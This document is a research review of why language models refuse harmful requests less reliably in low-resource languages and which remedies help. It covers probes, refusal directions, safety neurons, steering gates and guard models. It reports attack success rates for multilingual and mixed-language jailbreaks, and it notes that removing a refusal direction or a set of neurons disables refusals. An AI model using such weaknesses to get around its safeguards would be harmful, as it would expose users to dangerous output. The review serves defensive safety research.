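Translation errors could weaken this objection. Balani and Panda translated the prompts with a small model, and the difference between a harmful prompt and its harmless lookalike may depend on one word. If the translation lost that word, no probe could tell them apart. They checked the translations by translating them back into English and measuring the character overlap with the original prompts. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had nearly equal overlap, but the AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. Translation errors are therefore unlikely to explain the whole drop, though one wrong word would hardly change the character overlap.

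The cause of the drop is also unsettled. Qwen uses about eight tokens in Telugu for each English word, compared with about one in Mandarin, and the higher token count could dilute the signal. Once Balani and Panda controlled for token count and translation quality, a language's resource tier was no longer a statistically significant predictor of the drop. With only nine languages, they couldn't separate the effect of resource tier from that of token count. Hindi takes about as many tokens as Amharic on Qwen, but its drop was far smaller.

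The paper's description of XSTest is also muddled. It describes both sets of prompts in the hard test as safe, in which case the AUC would not measure anything about harm. This is probably a writing error, because XSTest has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, which match the numbers in the experiment.

Even if the hard test is sound, it doesn't overturn the main finding from Aziz and colleagues. Their models often failed to refuse plainly harmful requests even though the activations carried some easy cue, such as the topic, that would have been enough to identify them. The objection does undermine the idea that the models recognise harm as such in these languages. A model that only detects that a request is about explosives would also refuse a question about the history of mining if its refusal threshold were lower.

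That cue may be almost as superficial in English. Aziz and colleagues used a direction calculated from averages. In work by Schwarz that Balani and Panda describe, the same kind of direction had an AUC above 0.99 on unrelated prompts but only 0.59 to 0.69 on prompts matched for topic and form.

### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Ivanova repeated much of Wang and colleagues' procedure on Qwen2.5-14B with three new languages, and used English and Yoruba for comparison.

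| | Complied with harmful requests | After adding the English direction | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% | 0.065 |

Here the silhouette scores do fall roughly as refusals fall. In Bashkir and Tajik, the harmful and harmless clusters almost coincide, and adding the English direction only partly restored refusals. Ivanova concludes that the direction has limited power in languages the model represents poorly.

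Although the repair was only partial in Bashkir and Tajik, it cut compliance by 47 and 49 points, compared with 24 in Belarusian, where compliance was lower to begin with. The procedure limits how strongly the direction can be added, and Aziz and colleagues found that weaker languages need a stronger addition. Raising the limit might have restored more refusals in Bashkir and Tajik, or it might have made the model refuse everything.

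Ivanova also calculated a direction from each language's own prompts and removed it. The Belarusian direction behaved much like the English one. Removing the Tajik direction left compliance in Tajik unchanged. Removing the Bashkir direction lowered compliance in Bashkir from 88% to 72%, although removing a direction that drives refusals should raise compliance. Removing the English direction raised compliance to 98% in Bashkir and 99% in Tajik, so the model's few refusals in those languages seem to depend on the mechanism it uses to refuse in English.

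Ivanova measured the silhouettes at layer 30, where the English direction works best. The Bashkir direction was most similar to the English one at layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction at layers 20 to 25, so some of the apparent weakness may come from measuring at a layer that suits English.

The translation check was also weaker for Bashkir than for Belarusian and Tajik. Ivanova relied on knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi. Russian helps a great deal with Belarusian, and Farsi with Tajik, but Bashkir mainly shares loanwords with Russian.

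### Matched pairs in *Minionese*

Ifebi and colleagues examined the internals of Llama, Qwen and Aya using the matched harmful and harmless prompts from *Minionese*, which avoid much of the problem with PolyRefuse. They trained a separate probe for each language instead of reusing an English one, so their AUC measures whether information about harmfulness is present in any form that a simple classifier can find.

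In their top three resource tiers, the AUC was 0.85 or more from the early layers on, even for third-tier languages in which the models often complied. Ifebi and colleagues call this subthreshold activation, and Aziz and colleagues give essentially the same explanation. In the lowest tier, the AUC for Yoruba and Zulu fell towards chance in the late layers, and Guaraní had silhouette scores near or below zero throughout. In those languages, the information about harm seems to be largely missing by the time the model starts its answer.

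They also measured the angle between the direction that carries harm in English and the one in each other language. It was 40 to 65 degrees even for the top tier and 85 to 90 degrees for the lowest. Only the part of a signal that lies along the refusal direction can trigger a refusal, so a harm signal of size 4 contributes 2.0 at an angle of 60 degrees but only 0.35 at 85 degrees. A model could therefore have a strong harm signal in some language and still barely move towards refusing.

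But the measured angles are probably too large. In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions are close to 90 degrees apart, so random error in estimating a direction makes the angle larger. Each probe fitted thousands of numbers from at most 385 pairs. Wang and colleagues found roughly parallel directions using averages, which are less sensitive to this error.

The refusal mechanism seems intact. Ifebi and colleagues found no case in which the model had an adequate harm signal but suppressed the refusal. They searched for up to five directions that might control refusal. Only the first worked across languages, and even it hardly separated harmful from harmless prompts in the lowest tier. They conclude that developers would have to improve the model's detection of harm in these languages.

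Some of their broader claims go beyond the evidence. They report that transliteration destroys the harm signal and that mixing languages disrupts how the model identifies the language, but they present probes, silhouettes and angles only for plain translations. The three models also differed in how the harm and refusal signals were related. Languages with a stronger harm signal had a weaker refusal signal on Aya and Llama (correlations of −0.79 and −0.68) but a stronger one on Qwen (+0.53).

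### How far the accounts conflict

The studies disagree most directly about Yoruba. Aziz and colleagues found that harmful and harmless Yoruba prompts remained distinguishable, while Ifebi and colleagues found almost no difference between them in the late layers. Both studies tested two of the same models, so the choice of model can't fully explain the disagreement.

| | Harmless prompts | Where the direction or probe came from | Low-resource result |
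|---|---|---|---|
| Aziz and colleagues | Unrelated tasks | Ten high-resource languages | Harm still detectable in all six languages |
| Balani and Panda | Lookalikes | English | Much weaker, near chance in Amharic |
| Ifebi and colleagues | Matched pairs | Each language itself | Near chance in Yoruba and Zulu |
| Ivanova | Unrelated tasks | Each language itself | Clusters nearly coincide in Bashkir and Tajik |

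Much of the disagreement between the studies matches differences in the harmless prompts they used. The optimistic result came from harmless prompts unrelated to the harmful ones. Both studies that used harmless prompts similar to the harmful ones found that the signal breaks down in at least some low-resource languages. The most likely explanation is that the models detect the general subject of a Yoruba or Amharic request more reliably than exactly what it asks for.

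Ivanova used unrelated harmless prompts and still found poor separation, but the silhouette and the AUC measure different things. The silhouette uses every number in the activation, most of which have nothing to do with harm, whereas the AUC uses only the position along one direction. In the earlier example, the two groups average 1.5 and −1 along the harmfulness direction. If the activation also has 99 other numbers that vary randomly with the same spread, the AUC is still 0.96, but the silhouette is only about 0.015. A silhouette of 0.046 in Bashkir is therefore compatible with a high AUC, which Ivanova doesn't report. Calculating the AUC would show whether Bashkir really differs from the languages that Aziz and colleagues tested.

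Refusal rates alone can't settle whether a model recognises harm. Qwen2.5-7B refused even fewer harmful requests in Amharic than Qwen2.5-14B did in Tajik, yet Aziz and colleagues' classifier correctly labelled most of the harmful Amharic prompts.

Models probably fail both to recognise harm and to refuse requests they recognise as harmful, in proportions that depend on the language and the model. Most of the evidence suggests that in Hindi they recognise harm well enough but sometimes don't refuse. In Zulu and Guaraní, they seem to stop distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Swahili falls in between. In Aziz and colleagues' tests, Gemma separated harmful Swahili requests from harmless ones well and refused them, but Qwen refused few. Ifebi and colleagues found unusually weak separation in Swahili on all three of their models, which didn't include Gemma.

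Neither side of the dispute about training is therefore right about every language. Refusal training or a reset threshold could plausibly help a lot in languages where the signal is present but weak. In languages where the model can't distinguish a harmful request from a similar harmless one, a lower threshold would make it refuse more of both.

### Shared neurons and entangled features

A direction combines thousands of numbers, so it can't be used to identify which parts of the network produce refusals. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) examines individual neurons instead. It identifies a language's safety neurons by comparing neurons' activity on contrasting prompts, then checking that the selected neurons affect refusals. The safety neurons that a language has in common with English are called its shared safety neurons.

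If English has 100 safety neurons and another language has 80, and the two share 30, refusal training in English can help the other language mainly through those 30. This would explain why refusals carry over unevenly, and it resembles Li and colleagues' finding that English training reduced toxicity in many languages through a few dozen neurons.

Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, asked whether the parts of a model that deal with safety can be separated from those that track which language it is using. They used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into many simpler features, only a few of which are active at once. They selected the features that best predicted harmful answers, harmless answers and the language of the prompt.

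They measure entanglement by the similarity between the directions that safety features and language features write into the model's activations. In the late layers, where the safety features were most informative, the average similarity between harm and language features was 0.30 in Llama and 0.34 in Qwen. In Gemma, the values were only about 0.08 to 0.13.

Because of this entanglement, changing a model's safety features could also change the language of its answers. Switching off the harm features most active in Hindi reduced harmful answers on all three models, but Llama's and Qwen's answers also drifted out of Hindi and became less fluent, while Gemma's stayed in Hindi. In another experiment, replacing Vietnamese safety features with Chinese ones reduced the share of lines in Vietnamese by less than 1 percentage point on Llama, where the two sets of features had little in common, and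 by 61 points on Qwen, where they were very similar.

If Gemma keeps safety largely separate from language, a refusal learned in English might carry over more easily to other languages, which could help explain Gemma's better refusals in low-resource languages. Three models are too few to establish this link. Upadhyaya and Sikdar also used a publicly released set of autoencoders for Gemma but trained their own for the other two models, so some of the apparent difference between the models could come from the autoencoders.

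Upadhyaya and Sikdar also address a different question from the other studies, because they chose features that predict whether the model's *answer* will be harmful. Those features may track the decision to comply more than the recognition of harm. Hindi has the fewest resources of their eight languages, so the results can't show what happens in lower-resource languages such as Yoruba or Tajik. English shared the fewest safety features with the other languages, which is surprising if refusals in other languages derive from English ones. The researchers suggest that the dominance of English in training may still help refusals carry over.

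### Small open models

These measurements require access to a model's activations, so outsiders can make them only on models whose weights are public. The models compared in detail above have 7 to 14 billion parameters, except for a few that Wang and colleagues included. Developers of commercial chatbots could run the same tests on their own models, which are probably much larger.

Model size is likely to matter more for recognising harm than for refusing it. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested how often models could recover the goal of a request. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters recovered 99.2% of the goals in English but 10.0% to 48.4% in four lower-resource languages. Larger open models and closed models recovered 60.1% to 94.7% in those four languages.

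A small model that can't understand a request is unlikely to recognise the harm in it, except by picking up a few telling words. That fits the pattern of good separation on easy prompts and poor separation on lookalikes. The small models also produced fewer harmful answers in the lower-resource languages than in English (52.7% compared with 64.3%). Refusals stayed near 25%, so they don't explain the drop, but failed replies rose from 8.2% to 22.0%.

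Larger models understand more of these requests, so failures to recognise harm should become rarer as models grow. If a larger model still answers harmful requests more often in Swahili than in English, it is more likely to be recognising the harm but failing to refuse. None of these studies tests this explanation on a commercial model.

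## Trials of remedies

Researchers have tried to close the gap by training models on refusals in more languages, by targeting the layers and neurons that languages share, by adjusting a model's activations while it runs, and by screening text with a separate guard. Most of these remedies lower the attack success rate, but that alone doesn't make a remedy good, because a model that refuses everything also has a very low rate.

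In one trial by Aziz and colleagues, AdaSteer, a method that adjusts a model's activations, raised Llama-3.1-8B's refusals of harmful requests in Burmese from 40.2% to 91.3%. But its refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 8.0% to 92.2%, so its refusal selectivity, the difference between the two rates, fell from 32.2 points to −0.9.

A model that refuses everything scores zero for selectivity (100 − 100), as does one that refuses nothing. But models with different trade-offs can get the same score. A model that refuses 60% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones scores 55, the same as one that refuses 95% and 40%, so it helps to know both rates. A remedy can also make a model worse at ordinary tasks such as maths or translation, which neither rate measures.

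### Refusal examples in every language

The most direct remedy is to add refusal examples in the languages that lack them. Shen and colleagues had little success with this on Llama 2. *Aya Model* (2024), which describes an open model for 101 languages, reports a much better result.

The Aya team used safety context distillation. They gave an early version of the model harmful requests, with a preamble in the same language telling it to respond safely, and recorded its refusals. They then trained the final model on the same requests and refusals without the preamble, so that it would learn to refuse without being told. Each language had 1,360 requests, machine-translated from English, and the requests and refusals together made up 3% of the fine-tuning mixture.

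Human raters judged the model's answers to 120 other harmful requests in English, Arabic and Hindi. They rated 89% to 90% of the answers harmful without the safety examples, since the model then had no refusal training, and 4% to 11% with them. GPT-4 judged the answers in eight more languages. It rated 65% of the Zulu answers harmful without the safety examples, and no more than 13% in any language with them.

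The Zulu result is evidence against the view that later training can't help low-resource languages. However, much of the difference from Llama 2 may come from the underlying model, because Aya builds on mT5, whose pretraining covered all 101 languages, while Llama 2 is centred on English. The test was also fairly easy, because its requests and part of the training material both came from AdvBench, and the model may have learned to recognise that collection's style. The training also included every language in the test.

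The safety examples lowered the model's scores on general benchmarks by 0.2 to 3.2 points. The team also checked the model's answers to everyday prompts in English and Turkish for mistaken refusals and found only one, to a request for harmless financial advice. This result is encouraging but limited, because everyday prompts rarely resemble harmful ones.

Training a model on another model's refusals can also make it easier to jailbreak. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, a different Zhang group (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained open models on refusals by OpenAI's o1-mini. This generally helped, but jailbreak success rose by up to 16.6 points when the group left ambiguous refusals in the training data.

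### Safety context in pretraining

Lucas and colleagues propose moving this kind of training into pretraining. The model would then learn early what counts as abuse in a particular place, which groups need protection, and what a legitimate discussion of a sensitive subject looks like. The extra text would be far smaller than the rest of the pretraining data, and they would start with about 20 widely used languages.

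Lucas and colleagues cite the Aya work as evidence that safety context distillation during pretraining reduces harm by 78% to 89%, but the Aya team added its safety examples during fine-tuning, after pretraining. A fall from 89% to 11% is 78 points, which may be where the lower figure comes from. The reduction is real, but it isn't evidence about pretraining, and Lucas and colleagues ran no pretraining experiment of their own.

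If anything, the Aya result counts against their argument. It closely resembles one of the findings they said would change their minds, except that the gains came from fine-tuning instead of preference training.

The proposal could still be right. To test it, researchers would have to train two copies of a model on the same safety text, one during pretraining and the other only afterwards, and compare their refusals in languages such as Igbo.

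### English as the standard

Machine-translated training examples are often clumsy or wrong, especially in low-resource languages, and preference training is sensitive to such errors. Several methods therefore use the model's own behaviour in English as a guide. *MPO* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used a "reward gap" to measure how much more likely a model is to produce a safe reply than an unsafe one. The gap is the safe reply's average log-probability per token minus the unsafe reply's.

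For Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 1.58 in English, so a typical token of the safe reply was nearly five times as probable as one of the unsafe reply. In Swahili it was 0.05, so the two were almost equally probable. Languages with small gaps mostly had high attack success rates, though a smaller gap did not always mean a higher rate. For Qwen, the gap was slightly larger in Swahili than in Bengali, but attacks succeeded 98% of the time in Swahili and 69% in Bengali.

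MPO trains the model to reduce

(β × gap_target − gap_English)² + ‖*h* − *h*_original‖²

The first part moves the gap in the target language towards the model's original English gap, with β setting the scale. The second part penalises changes to *h*, the model's activations for English requests, so that training preserves the English behaviour it is copying.

Zhao and colleagues translated 100 pairs of safe and unsafe replies into six languages, for 700 pairs including the English ones. They then tested the models on MultiJail and on a set of mixed-language prompts by Yoo and colleagues. They counted any reply other than a meaningful refusal as a successful attack.

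| Attack success | Llama before | Llama with MPO | Gemma before | Gemma with MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.6% | 2.2% | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| Chinese | 20.3% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 4.8% |
| Korean | 52.4% | 4.8% | 14.6% | 7.0% |
| Arabic | 16.8% | 1.9% | 4.1% | 3.8% |
| Bengali | 49.5% | 12.4% | 20.3% | 16.5% |
| Swahili | 37.8% | 10.8% | 14.6% | 7.9% |
| Mixed languages | 18.1% | 1.6% | 4.8% | 1.9% |

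Llama improved substantially, including on mixed-language prompts. Gemma had less room to improve, and in Bengali it refused only about 12 more of the 315 requests than before.

The results depended heavily on the training method. With the same 700 pairs, direct preference optimisation cut Llama's average attack success rate on MultiJail from 31.9% to 14.7%, and MPO cut it to 6.0%, but CPO raised it to 44.2%. Preference training can therefore work outside English, but some methods can leave a model less safe than before.

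The results suggest that MPO does more than copy English behaviour. If it only brought other languages into line with English, their attack success rates should have settled near Llama's original English rate of 14.6%, but they all fell below it, as did the English rate. The model must have become more likely to refuse in general, which makes its over-refusal rate especially important, but the team's three tests of ordinary ability (conversation, exam questions and maths) don't measure it. Exam scores fell by less than a point, and maths scores in the six other languages rose by about 2 points for Gemma and 5 for Llama.

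### Layers that languages share

Collecting safety examples in every language is impractical, so it matters whether a remedy works in languages its training examples don't cover. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed the method in *LASA* to do this. They first looked for the layer where the model's internal representation of a text depends most on its meaning and least on its language.

To find the layer they call the semantic bottleneck, Yang and colleagues translated a set of requests into several languages and calculated two silhouette scores at every layer. One score measures how well the activations cluster by language, and the other measures how well they cluster by request. The activations group mainly by language near the input and the output, but translations of the same request lie close together in the middle layers. The semantic bottleneck is the layer where the two scores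 differ most, which is layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B.

They then trained a small classifier on that layer's activations to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and trained the model to use the classifier's output when it answers. All the training was in English, Chinese and Korean. They also trained models with other methods, including MPO, in the same three languages, then tested all the methods in ten languages.

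| Attack success in languages without safety training | Unmodified | MPO | Best other rival | LASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Swahili, MultiJail | 46% | 28% | 19% | 8% |
| Llama, Swahili, HarmBench | 58% | 31% | 23% | 16% |
| Llama, Bengali, HarmBench | 65% | 19% | 15% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Swahili, MultiJail | 56% | 46% | 44% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Swahili, HarmBench | 86% | 72% | 56% | 25% |
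| Qwen2.5-7B, Bengali, HarmBench | 52% | 32% | 14% | 16% |

LASA clearly outperformed the other methods in Swahili, particularly on Qwen, but did no better than the best ordinary method in Bengali on HarmBench. Nearly all the rates are whole percentages, which suggests about 100 requests per language, so differences of a few points mean little.

MPO did much worse here than in its creators' trial, where it lowered Llama's rate in Swahili to 10.8%. The most likely reason is that Zhao and colleagues trained it on Swahili and Yang and colleagues didn't. MPO still helped somewhat, so part of the English behaviour carries over without examples in the target language.

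The choice of layer seems essential. When Yang and colleagues attached the classifier to Llama's last layer, the average attack success rate was 8.0%, compared with 2.8% at the bottleneck. Ordinary preference training without a classifier gave 4.4%.

LASA may help in some of the languages with the least text. Ifebi and colleagues found that the harm signal in Yoruba and Zulu faded in the late layers, so reading it in the middle of the network might recover some of it. In Guaraní, they found poor separation throughout the network, so LASA would have little signal to read. Yang and colleagues found that the classifier's accuracy in Swahili rose with a model's exam scores in Swahili before levelling off, so the method depends on the model understanding the language. The lowest-resource languages they tested were Bengali, Swahili and Javanese.

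Another test used prompts written partly in emoji. When the emoji closely matched the words they replaced, LASA cut attack success from 29% to 3%. When the model had to infer the emoji's meaning, LASA cut the rate only from 33% to 11%, and an ordinary training method did better, at 4%. Mixed-language prompts are probably more like the closely matched emoji prompts, as long as the model knows both languages.

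LASA doesn't seem to damage ordinary ability. Qwen's average exam score in languages other than English even rose, from 48.8% to 58.3%. Safety training alone is unlikely to explain such a large gain, and the general conversation data the team also trained on may have helped. The paper's averages over the three ability tests aren't meaningful because they combine percentages with scores out of ten. Yang and colleagues also limited the work to requests that are clearly harmful or clearly harmless, so it can't show how often the model would refuse a harmless question that sounds dangerous.

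### Neurons that languages share

Xie, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Kernel*, searched for shared neurons instead of a shared layer. In each of six languages, they listed the 5,000 neurons that responded most distinctly to unsafe prompts. The neurons on all six lists, the safety kernel, make up 0.12% of those they examined in Qwen3-8B. Switching these off raised the attack success rate from 16.4% to 69.1%, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons raised it only to 17.6%.

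They then fine-tuned the models on harmful requests paired with safe replies, changing only the outputs of the kernel neurons. For comparison, they repeated the fine-tuning without that restriction.

| | Attack success | Exam score | Maths score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, unmodified | 26.5% | 67.8% | 47.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, unrestricted | 4.7% | 65.9% | 38.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, kernel only | 5.3% | 67.0% | 46.1% |
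| Qwen3-8B, unmodified | 16.4% | 72.6% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, unrestricted | 5.5% | 71.3% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, kernel only | 7.5% | 72.4% | 58.0% |

Unrestricted training made the models slightly safer but lowered their maths scores by 9 to 12 points. With the kernel, they kept nearly all their maths ability and most of the safety gain. Choosing neurons that the languages share helped only a little. Training an equal number of neurons picked from English alone gave 6.8% on Llama and 8.3% on Qwen.

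The method also worked in five languages that Xie and colleagues left out when they identified the kernel: Vietnamese, Javanese, German, Japanese and Russian. In those languages, the average attack success rate fell from 18.7% to 4.8% on Llama, but only from 14.4% to 9.0% on Qwen. This is a weaker test than LASA's, because leaving a language out of the search for neurons doesn't keep it out of the fine-tuning data.

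Xie and colleagues' comparison with rival methods is unreliable. Their figures for MPO on Llama are identical to those Zhao and colleagues published, although the two teams measured very different attack success rates against unmodified Llama. In Bengali on MultiJail, for example, the rate is 65.7% in one paper and 49.5% in the other. Xie and colleagues therefore probably copied the MPO figures instead of running MPO under their own conditions.

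### Steering a model as it runs

Aziz and colleagues tried a remedy that doesn't change the model's weights. Harmful prompts in low-resource languages often get harmfulness scores too low to trigger a refusal, so they built what they call a few-shot latent gate, which classifies a prompt as harmful or not and adjusts the model's activations accordingly.

To build the gate, the team calculated a harmfulness direction for each of ten high-resource languages and derived ten directions from these. They trained a simple classifier to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones using each prompt's position along each derived direction. They then used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language to set the classifier's threshold.

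For each prompt, the gate reads the activation at one middle layer. If the classifier labels the prompt harmful, the gate adds the harmfulness direction to the activation, which pushes the model towards refusing. Otherwise, it removes the activation's component along that direction, which makes a mistaken refusal less likely. The size of the push is the difference between the upper-quartile score for harmful prompts and the lower-quartile score for harmless ones, both taken from high-resource languages.

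Aziz and colleagues compared the gate with two earlier steering methods, CAST and AdaSteer, using the same examples for all three. The figures are averages over three models and six low-resource languages.

| | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified models | 43.9% | 9.8% | 34.1 |
| Latent gate | 67.2% | 12.7% | 54.5 |
| CAST | 51.9% | 18.3% | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer | 59.6% | 52.8% | 6.8 |

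CAST was no more selective than doing nothing, and AdaSteer was much worse. The comparison is a little unfair to AdaSteer, because its selectivity averages about 29 with the data its creators released. The 6.8 mostly reflects how badly it performed with the new examples. Neither version comes close to the gate.

The gate's average hides large differences between models and languages.

| Before → after | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Selectivity |
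|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Swahili | 86.2% → 96.7% | 1.0% → 3.6% | 85.2 → 93.1 |
| Gemma, Yoruba | 66.6% → 90.4% | 30.4% → 25.6% | 36.2 → 64.8 |
| Qwen, Yoruba | 43.5% → 87.2% | 39.8% → 48.6% | 3.7 → 38.6 |
| Qwen, Amharic | 4.4% → 32.2% | 5.4% → 10.4% | −1.0 → 21.8 |
| Llama, Amharic | 9.8% → 32.3% | 7.0% → 8.4% | 2.8 → 23.9 |
| Llama, Yoruba | 20.8% → 32.7% | 9.8% → 9.2% | 11.0 → 23.5 |

Even with the gate, Qwen and Llama failed to refuse about two thirds of harmful requests in Amharic. In Yoruba, Qwen refused most harmful requests but also almost half the harmless ones, so a Yoruba speaker would find it nearly unusable.

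The team also tested the gate without any examples in the target language. Average selectivity rose from 15.3 to 38.6 on Qwen and from 60.1 to 75.6 on Gemma, but fell from 26.6 to 19.0 on Llama. The gate can therefore help in a language absent from its training, but it lowers selectivity on some models. To find out whether it helps on a given model, a developer would need labelled examples in the language, though only 64 per language.

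The effect on ordinary ability was tiny, with exam scores in four of the languages changing by about a point at most. But the unmodified models scored little better than guessing on those exams, so their scores had little room to fall. The over-refusal rate may also be too favourable, because the harmless prompts were everyday tasks. Balani and Panda's results suggest that the gate would make more mistakes on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Each prompt in the main comparison was in a single language, so the comparison doesn't show how the gate handles prompts that mix languages.

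The gate slowed answers by only 0.7% to 2.2%, less than either rival did. But like the measurements it is based on, it requires access to the model's activations.

### Guard models and translation

A guard model works with any chatbot, because it needs only the text. Lemofouet and colleagues describe several guards from 2025 built for languages other than English:

| Guard | Languages | Reported result |
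|---|---|---|
| CultureGuard | Nine, including Hindi and Thai | Better outside English than guards trained on translated English data |
| SEALGuard | Nine in Southeast Asia | 48% better than LlamaGuard at blocking attacks |
| LionGuard 2 | Languages of Singapore, including mixed Singlish | Better than commercial moderation services across 17 benchmarks |
| MrGuard | Eight | More than 15% better on average, and robust to mixed languages |

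The LionGuard 2 comparison is the most relevant to deployed systems because it includes classifiers that companies sell, but it doesn't show how well the private guards around ChatGPT or Claude work. LionGuard 2 also reports that translating training data made its guard worse, probably because machine translations don't match how people in Singapore write. CultureGuard reportedly also works in languages absent from its training.

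The 48% for SEALGuard is hard to interpret because it could be a relative improvement or a gain in percentage points. If LlamaGuard, Meta's guard model, blocked half of the attacks, SEALGuard would have blocked 74% on the first reading and 98% on the second. Blocking rates also leave out harmless messages that a guard blocks by mistake. MrGuard's result is more informative in this respect because it uses the F1 score, which falls both when a guard misses harmful text and when it flags harmless text.

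A smaller gap between languages doesn't always mean a better guard either. In their test on English dialects, Lucas and colleagues gave guard models eight worked examples before each decision. The gap in accuracy between Standard American English and the average dialect shrank from 15.7 points to 1.8. But accuracy in Standard American English fell from 82.8% to 67.7%, and accuracy in the average dialect also fell slightly.

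The alternative is to translate each message into English and use an English guard. Lemofouet and colleagues cite Bell and colleagues (2025), who found that this approach beat multilingual classifiers in most low-resource languages. Bell and colleagues studied toxic language, which a guard can often recognise from a few words. Detecting a polite request for help with a fraud would depend more on an accurate translation.

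Translation errors limit how well the method can work. Suppose an English guard catches 95% of harmful messages, but the translation preserves the harmful meaning only 80% of the time. Together they catch about 76%, so a guard trained directly on the language is better if it catches more than that. As translation improves, the English guard becomes the better choice in more languages, and developers don't have to retrain it for each one.

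Lucas and colleagues object that translation loses the cultural context that sometimes determines whether a message is harmful, and that attackers can target the translation step itself. They add that translated text differs systematically from what people write, so the guard checks text the user never wrote. These seem to be good reasons not to rely on translation alone, especially for slurs and local euphemisms. They matter less for requests that are dangerous in any culture, such as asking how to make a weapon.

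They also object to the delay and cost, but they don't measure the delay. The only figure they give is that text in some scripts costs up to 5.6 times as much to process as the same content in English. That extra cost comes from how models split text into tokens, and users already pay it when the chatbot reads their message. Translation does add a step before the guard can begin, and screening replies is slower still because the system has to translate at least part of the answer before showing it.

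### What developers report using

Developers publish little about which of these remedies they use. Lucas and colleagues give one commercial example, Cohere's Command A. Cohere, whose research community helped to build Aya, used model merging in Command A, combining the weights of a model trained for safety with those of a model trained for general ability. Lucas and colleagues give no refusal rates by language for Command A.

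According to Zhao and colleagues, the developers of Llama, Gemma and Qwen treat the languages in the MPO trial as outside the scope of their safety training and stress that anyone who deploys the models in those languages should do more safety work. A company that adapts one of these models to a new language could make it less safe by accident. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Upadhayay and Behzadan in which fine-tuning on a new language weakened a model's refusals, although all the training data was harmless.
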